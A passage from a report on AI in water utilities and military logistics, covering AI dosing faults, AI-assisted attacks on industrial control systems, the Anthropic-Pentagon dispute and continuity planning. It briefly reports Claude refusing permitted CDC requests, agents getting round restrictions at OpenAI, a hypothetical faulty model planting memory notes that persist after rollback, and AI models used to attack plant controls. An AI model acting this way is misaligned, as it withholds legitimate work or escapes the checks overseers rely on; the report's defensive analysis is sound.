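| Monitoring software on each device | It can slow weak processors or void a warranty | Monitor the network and watch for unexpected changes |
| Cutting off a suspect system | It can stop a critical process | Agree with operators in advance what to disconnect, and when |

These adaptations also help with AI. A gateway in front of a controller can check the model's identity when the controller can't. The April guide also mentions read and write permissions for individual data points, which could let a dosing model read all the water-quality sensors but write only the chlorine setpoint. However, an attacker who gets past the gateway may find controllers that still accept commands without checking who sent them.

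### Three ways to connect a model

| Design | Connection to the plant | What a bad output can do |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses exported data | Data goes out, and no commands come back | Cause a needless repair or miss a fault |
| Recommends a setting | An operator enters the setting | Affect the process if the operator accepts it |
| Changes the setting | The model sends commands to the controller | Affect the process at once, within the controller's limits |

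Using AI to analyse exported data suits maintenance, where a few hours' delay rarely matters. A data diode can ensure that data only flows out of the control system. But this design can't help when a river suddenly turns muddy and a water treatment plant needs to change its chemical dose within minutes.

AI can give operators timely recommendations and still leave the decision to them. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes a model that recommends chlorine doses, which operators follow nearly 100 per cent of the time. The plant has met its permit throughout. At another plant, in Wilmington, Delaware, laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days, so operators used to add extra chlorine to be safe. Like Claude Code's 93 per cent approval rate, the rate at which operators follow recommendations at the first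 plant doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong one or accept it through automation bias.

South Korea has gone further. State-owned K-water finished piloting AI operation at its Hwaseong drinking-water plant in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024 (K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*). Hwaseong can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, and people are little involved in setting its chemical doses, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited the plant, reports that AI also controls inlet valves and manages filtration.

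The argument for this design is that AI can respond faster than an operator. According to K-water's slides, published by the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025), an operator takes more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. But the nine agencies advise limiting AI's active control of OT without a person in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice.

Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes another Korean project, which adds a check by testing each AI prediction on a digital twin of the water plant before applying it. Every hour, seven models predict the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together. The institute that developed the system plans to try it on other kinds of raw water. Those trials matter because a digital twin based on the same data as the models may share their mistakes.

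The reported savings in chemicals and energy are large. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (2025) reports a 33.7 per cent cut in coagulant use in on-site tests. The Korean company SK ecoplant cut the energy used by air blowers at a wastewater plant by about 37.2 per cent in its own trial of automatic AI operation (Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*). In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia (2026) trained chlorination controllers that beat a standard learning method, but only in simulation. These results don't show how the systems respond to a broken sensor. To judge their safety, a utility would need to know how often they chose a wrong dose and how long it took someone to notice.

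### A chlorine dose with a faulty sensor

Take an invented plant that supplies 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour. It normally adds 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Material in the water uses up 1.0, and the remaining 1.0 protects the water on its way through the pipes:

remaining chlorine = dose − chlorine used up

The plant has four layers:

1. A sensor at the outlet measures the remaining chlorine.
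2. A model reads the sensor and recommends a dose, aiming for 1.0 milligram per litre at the outlet.
3. The controller accepts only doses between 1.4 and 3.0.
4. An independent safety system with its own sensor stops water leaving the plant if the remaining chlorine falls below 0.3 or rises above 4.0.

Suppose the operator accepts whatever the model recommends. All figures in the table are in milligrams per litre.

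| Fault in the main sensor | Model's dose | Dose allowed | Chlorine really left | Safety system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads zero | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Does nothing |
| Sticks at 1.5, then heavy rain | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4, then 0.1 | Stops the supply |
| Reads 0.5 too high | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Does nothing |

When the sensor reads zero, the controller's upper limit prevents a severe overdose, though the plant still wastes a kilogram of chlorine an hour and customers may complain about the taste. Without the limit, the water would contain 5.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre and the safety system would have to stop the supply.

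When the sensor sticks at 1.5, the model keeps lowering the dose because the reading never falls, but the controller holds the dose at 1.4. Rain then washes more organic material into the river, which uses up 1.3 of the chlorine and leaves only 0.1. US rules don't allow chlorine entering the pipes to stay below 0.2 for more than four hours. The safety system detects the problem with its own sensor and stops the outlet pumps. If it had shared the main sensor, it would have read 1.5 and done nothing. The town can then use treated water from a storage tank, but 8,000 cubic metres lasts only eight hours.

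The chlorine sensor that reads 0.5 too high sets off no alarm. The operator's screen shows the ideal 1.0, although the water contains only 0.5. If the pipes use up half the remaining chlorine every 12 hours, a house 24 hours from the plant gets 0.125 instead of 0.25. The error could go on for weeks and leave the water poorly protected if contamination enters a pipe. Someone who tampered with the sensor or the model could cause the same error on purpose.

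An operator could find the error by testing a water sample by hand, which takes a few minutes. Software could also compare the two sensors and raise an alarm if they differ by more than 0.3. The safety system can send its readings for this comparison without accepting commands. But two identical sensors might become dirty at the same rate, so a different kind would help. *Ensuring microbial water quality for on-site water reuse* suggests automating chlorination with sensors that measure the water's oxidising power, which cost less and need less maintenance than chlorine sensors.

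Tighter limits would reduce the remaining error but could block a correct dose. If a severe storm caused the water to consume 2.5 milligrams per litre, the plant would need a dose of 3.5 to leave 1.0, but the controller would allow only 3.0, leaving 0.5. Operators therefore need a way to change the limits in an emergency, and the model must not have permission to do so.

### Attacks in which AI played a part

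Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the clearest public case of an attacker using AI to try to reach a water utility's control systems. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. One target was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. After the attacker entered its office network in January, Claude identified a gateway to the industrial systems as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Automated attempts to guess the gateway's password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

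Dragos, which sells OT security, found that the AI relied on known techniques but greatly reduced the time and skill the attacker needed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports a similar result from a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which AI models achieved all eight attack goals against a simulated factory, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' own commands. One run went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. A setting on the equipment itself blocked one attempt to start a motor remotely, which is a reason to keep some controls that no network command can override.

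Recent attacks have disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. The Monterrey case shows that AI can bring an unskilled attacker closer to a plant's controls, but Help Net Security reports that, as of October, nobody had publicly attributed any of the US or British attacks to AI.

### Which rules are binding

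| Rules | Where they bind | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Where a law, regulator or contract adopts them | Security of industrial control systems |
| North American grid reliability standards | Owners and operators of the main power grid in the United States and much of Canada | Cyber security of equipment that affects the grid |
| EU AI Act | The European Union, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | AI safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure |

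IEC 62443, a family of international standards, divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them and sets a security level for each. The level depends partly on the skill and resources of the attackers the zone should withstand. If AI gives a novice some of an expert's skill, as it seems to have done in Monterrey, a plant may need a higher level than its operator chose a few years ago.

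The grid standards apply whether or not the equipment contains AI, and US companies that break them can face fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. They focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that controls a large power station's output would probably meet that test, but one that studies last month's data on another network usually would not. The standards also protect sensitive information about grid systems.

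The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and cyber security. Operators will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. A model whose failure could leave drinking water without enough chlorine would probably count as a safety component, while one that schedules routine pump repairs probably would not. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

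If a water utility in Ohio let an AI model set its chlorine dose, neither the grid standards nor the EU AI Act would apply, and IEC 62443 would bind the utility only if a contract or another rule required it. US drinking-water law would still regulate the chlorine in the water. If the utility served more than 3,300 people, it would also have to assess the risks to its automated systems, but only every five years.

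## Can the mission go on when the AI fails or is withdrawn?

The town whose safety system stops the outlet pumps has eight hours of water in its storage tank, so the utility has eight hours to restore the supply. An organisation that depends on an AI model needs a similar reserve to keep working while it restores or replaces the model. In February 2026 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's Claude off its networks, and the removal took about seven months. Work continued largely because Claude kept running while staff moved to other models. A sudden loss would leave much less time to switch, and so would a model that starts giving wrong answers without anyone noticing.

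### How long the task can wait

Continuity planning starts with the task, not the computer. For the logistics staff, the essential function is getting fuel to units before they run out, and the planning assistant is only one way of doing it. Suppose Depot 4 holds three days' fuel and a delivery takes two. Orders can then be one day late before the depot runs dry, so the maximum tolerable outage is 24 hours. That day has to cover every stage of the response:

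time to notice + time to decide + time to recover ≤ 24 hours

Planners set a shorter recovery time objective, perhaps four hours, for getting orders moving again by any means. They also set a recovery point objective, which limits how much recent data can be lost. If that limit is 15 minutes, the supply system has to copy its records elsewhere at least every 15 minutes.

An alternate is a substitute that staff prepare in advance, such as a second model, another site, or clerks with telephones and printed forms. It can do less than the original. If the headquarters receives 50 orders an hour, ten of them urgent, and staff can handle 25 by hand, they can send every urgent order throughout an outage. The backlog of other orders will grow by 25 an hour, reaching 200 after an eight-hour shift. Commanders should agree beforehand which orders count as urgent, because units are likely to claim during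 an outage that their own orders are urgent.

### Four failures

| Failure | How staff find out | What they can use instead | Before they return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | At once | A local model, or telephone and paper | Merge the orders made offline |
| Degraded accuracy | From checks, perhaps after days | An older model, or drafts by hand | Recheck orders back to when the errors began |
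| Compromise | From an alert or from a victim | A system that shares no credentials with the assistant | Rebuild from clean copies and cancel old credentials |
| Loss of the supplier | From a notice, hours or months ahead | A second model that has already passed its tests | Repeat the tests and retrain staff |

Most continuity plans work best for a lost connection. If the assistant went offline for two hours, the outage would delay about 100 orders, and staff would know which ones.

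Suppose instead that the assistant starts getting 5 per cent of its orders wrong, and nobody notices for ten days. By then it has drafted 4,000 orders, about 200 of them wrong. Rechecking all 4,000 at five minutes each takes 333 hours, and some of the fuel has already gone to the wrong place. The depot's 24 hours ran out before recovery began. A compromise can look the same, except that an attacker may choose which orders to spoil.

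The usual signal for switching to the alternate is a server that stops responding. In this case the server keeps responding, so the headquarters needs a signal based on accuracy. Each morning, software could give the assistant 20 new jobs with known answers. If the assistant gets 5 per cent of jobs wrong, this test has about a 64 per cent chance of revealing at least one mistake on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within three days. Three days is better than ten but still longer than the depot can wait, so officers should also draft some urgent orders themselves, without seeing the assistant's version, and compare the two.

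### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the main source for the following account of the dispute. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

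In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

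The Pentagon argued that the government decides how its forces fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. According to Emil Michael, Anthropic said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If so, the objection is a strong one, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to respond. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

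On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

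Michael warned in his written justification that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations. In court, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already on the Pentagon's systems and argued instead that the company might put unwanted behaviour into a future version.

### Two court rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

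The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the parallel designation during a war. It weighed the Pentagon's needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the contract allowed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the legal test is a company's conduct rather than its motives.

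This fear has a technical basis because testing can't rule out hidden behaviour in a new model. That is true of every supplier, but the majority gave weight to Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a policy institute that sided with the government, makes the related argument that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations, even if it never intends sabotage.

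Restrictions can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't guarantee that a model will answer, so buyers need to test for refusals on their own tasks.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law against hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, when it was still pending (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge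 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### How replaceable Claude was

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude almost immediately after the president's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March, the first working day after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which a continuity plan would already have listed.

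The Pentagon had a harder job because Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. At the same time, the Pentagon was increasing its dependence on Maven. On 9 March Feinberg ordered that it become a permanent programme with stable funding. US forces were already relying on it in a war with Iran (The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*).

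Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed, or prepared to return to Claude because they expected a settlement.

It is unclear when the Pentagon finished removing Claude from Maven, because two accounts are hard to reconcile. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. The Pentagon confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

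The case shows that a large military can replace its main AI model during a war. No public report describes an operation that failed because of the change. The Pentagon also moved faster than Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, expected. He had told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The conditions were favourable, though, because Claude kept working during the transition and rival models were available. Even so, the Pentagon's confirmation came more than five weeks after Hegseth's six-month deadline. The court cases and hopes of a settlement may have slowed the work, so technical difficulty may not explain all of the seven months.

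Nobody has published error rates from before and after the change either. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. An IT contractor who considered Claude the best told Military Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both had a position to defend, and their opinions don't show whether Maven's analysis got better or worse.

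A headquarters that can wait only 24 hours for fuel orders can't depend on a replacement that takes seven months. It needs a second model that staff have already tested and an official has accepted. Michael similarly called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

### When suppliers stop for their own reasons

Other interruptions in 2026 included the suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and a pause at OpenAI in September after its agents got round restrictions. OpenAI paused training and its most capable models' use of tools. It is not publicly known whether either interruption affected government users, although ChatGPT had joined GenAI.mil less than a month before OpenAI's pause.

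If a pause on tool use did reach the headquarters, the assistant could still answer questions about text that officers pasted in, but it couldn't fetch reports or draft orders in the supply system. Staff might see a working chat window and not realise at first that these functions had stopped.

The effect of withdrawing a model would depend on where it runs. A supplier can switch off a hosted model for every customer at once. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic can't alter or shut down a Claude model installed on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon lost Claude because of its own government's orders, although the software could have kept running. A contract should therefore specify how long the buyer may use an installed model after the relationship ends.

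### What has to change along with the model

An engineer may need only an afternoon to connect the assistant to a different model, because many suppliers accept requests in similar formats. But Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play" once an organisation has built them into its work.

The headquarters' system prompt, for instance, includes an instruction to use litres because the old model used to switch to gallons. The new model may not need that instruction and may follow another too literally. It may also fill in the supply tool's date field as month and day instead of day and month, so that an order for 3 April becomes one for 4 March. Engineers have to retest every tool, including what the model does when a tool returns an error.

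Officers then have to repeat the 25-hour review of 300 drafts, and the new model needs its own security assessment. Even if everyone works quickly, they are unlikely to finish both within the four-hour recovery target.

Staff habits change more slowly than the model. Officers may have learned that the old model confuses two depots with similar names, so they always check the depot. The new model gets the names right but leaves out fuel for the return journey, and for the first few weeks nobody looks for that mistake.

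The headquarters can do most of this work in advance. If it runs its second model on 300 past jobs every three months, the reviews take about 100 hours a year. Staff can correct the prompts as they go, and a few officers can use the second model for real work so that somebody always knows its faults.

### Units that lose their connection

A unit in the field may lose its link to headquarters for hours because of jamming or hills, so it can carry a small open-weight model on its own computer. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop, unlike the 140-gigabyte model at headquarters. The smaller model will usually make more mistakes, so the unit should use it for simple jobs, such as searching manuals and filling in forms.

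The local model's documents are only as recent as the last connection, so the screen should show the date of that connection. If an administrator removes someone's access, the laptop won't receive the change until it reconnects, so offline permissions should expire after a fixed time and set lower limits on what the assistant may order. The enemy might capture the laptop, so it should hold only the documents the unit needs.

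When the link returns, the unit's saved orders reach the supply system, including any that a soldier has already sent by radio. If both versions of an order have the same number, the system can reject the duplicate, but if the soldier made up a new number, the depot may receive the fuel twice. Paper forms with preprinted order numbers would prevent this. Some units will need a fallback that doesn't use a computer, like the whiteboard maps that soldiers kept during the Army's July exercise.

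### What remains after a rollback

Suppose the headquarters installs a new model on Monday and discovers on Wednesday evening that the new model has been inflating orders for Depot 4. Engineers restore the old model within minutes, but the faulty one has already drafted three days of orders, and some have left the depot. It has also saved a note in the assistant's memory that Depot 4 needs 40,000 litres a week, and changed a forecast in the stock records to match. The old model reads the note and the forecast, and continues to inflate the orders.

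Restoring everything from Sunday's backup would remove the note and the forecast, but also three days of correct entries by people. The headquarters should instead:

1. Stop the assistant from writing anything, and keep a copy of its memory for investigators.
2. Use the log to list every order, note and record that the faulty version created or changed.
3. Restore the old model with its prompt, tools and document index, and the memory from before Monday.
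4. Measure the fuel in the tanks and correct the stock records from that measurement.
5. Cancel or change orders that have not left, and tell units about those that have.
6. Rerun the tests before the assistant starts drafting again.

The list in step 2 also has to include work based on the faulty output, such as a convoy schedule an officer drew up from the inflated forecast. If the cause was an attack, the team has to look further back than Monday, because the attacker may have altered the backups too.

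### Backups that share a weakness

A headquarters with three alternatives can still lose them all on the same day. Suppose the main model, a second supplier's model and a local model each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on a given day is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a common cause that stops all three:

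0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The remaining failures are independent and add less than one in a million (0.009³) to the daily chance that all three systems fail together. The three will therefore fail together about once every 1,000 days, or just under three years. A fourth system with the same weakness would hardly change that figure.

Shared causes of failure at the headquarters include the power supply, the login service and the document library. A false report planted in the library, for example, could mislead all three models at once. Models from different companies also tend to make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

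Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon well against losing one company, but less well against faults in what their models have in common. The headquarters' last alternate should therefore share as little as possible with the others. Telephones and a printed stock list meet that requirement, as long as the list was printed before errors entered the records.

### Keeping people able to do the work

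Staff also have to remember how to work without the AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

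Lack of practice weakens some skills more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. By analogy, logistics officers may still know how to fill in an order form but be slower to notice that a quantity makes no sense. Neither study tested military staff, and there appears to be no published measurement of how fast soldiers lose planning skills when an AI agent does the work.

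The headquarters could test its people and its alternates together in a one-day exercise, using past jobs on a copy of the supply system so that no real fuel moves. Staff would know which week the exercise was planned for, but not which day.

| Time | What the organisers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Cut the connection to the assistant | Whether all ten urgent orders an hour go out by hand, and how many are wrong |
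| 10:00 | Restore the connection | Duplicate or missing orders |
| 11:00 | Secretly make the assistant add 20 per cent to every order for one depot | Time until someone objects, and wrong orders sent by then |
| 14:00 | Reveal the fault and announce that an attacker caused it | Whether staff find every affected order, note and record |
| 16:00 | Withdraw the main model for good | Time until the second model drafts an order that passes the checks |

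Officers who joined after the assistant arrived should take a full part in the first two hours, since they may never have ordered fuel by hand. The organisers should also send the most experienced officer home for the day, because a real failure may happen when that person is on leave. If nobody has noticed the extra 20 per cent by 14:00, the organisers should postpone the announcement and leave the fault running for the next shift, to see whether they notice it.
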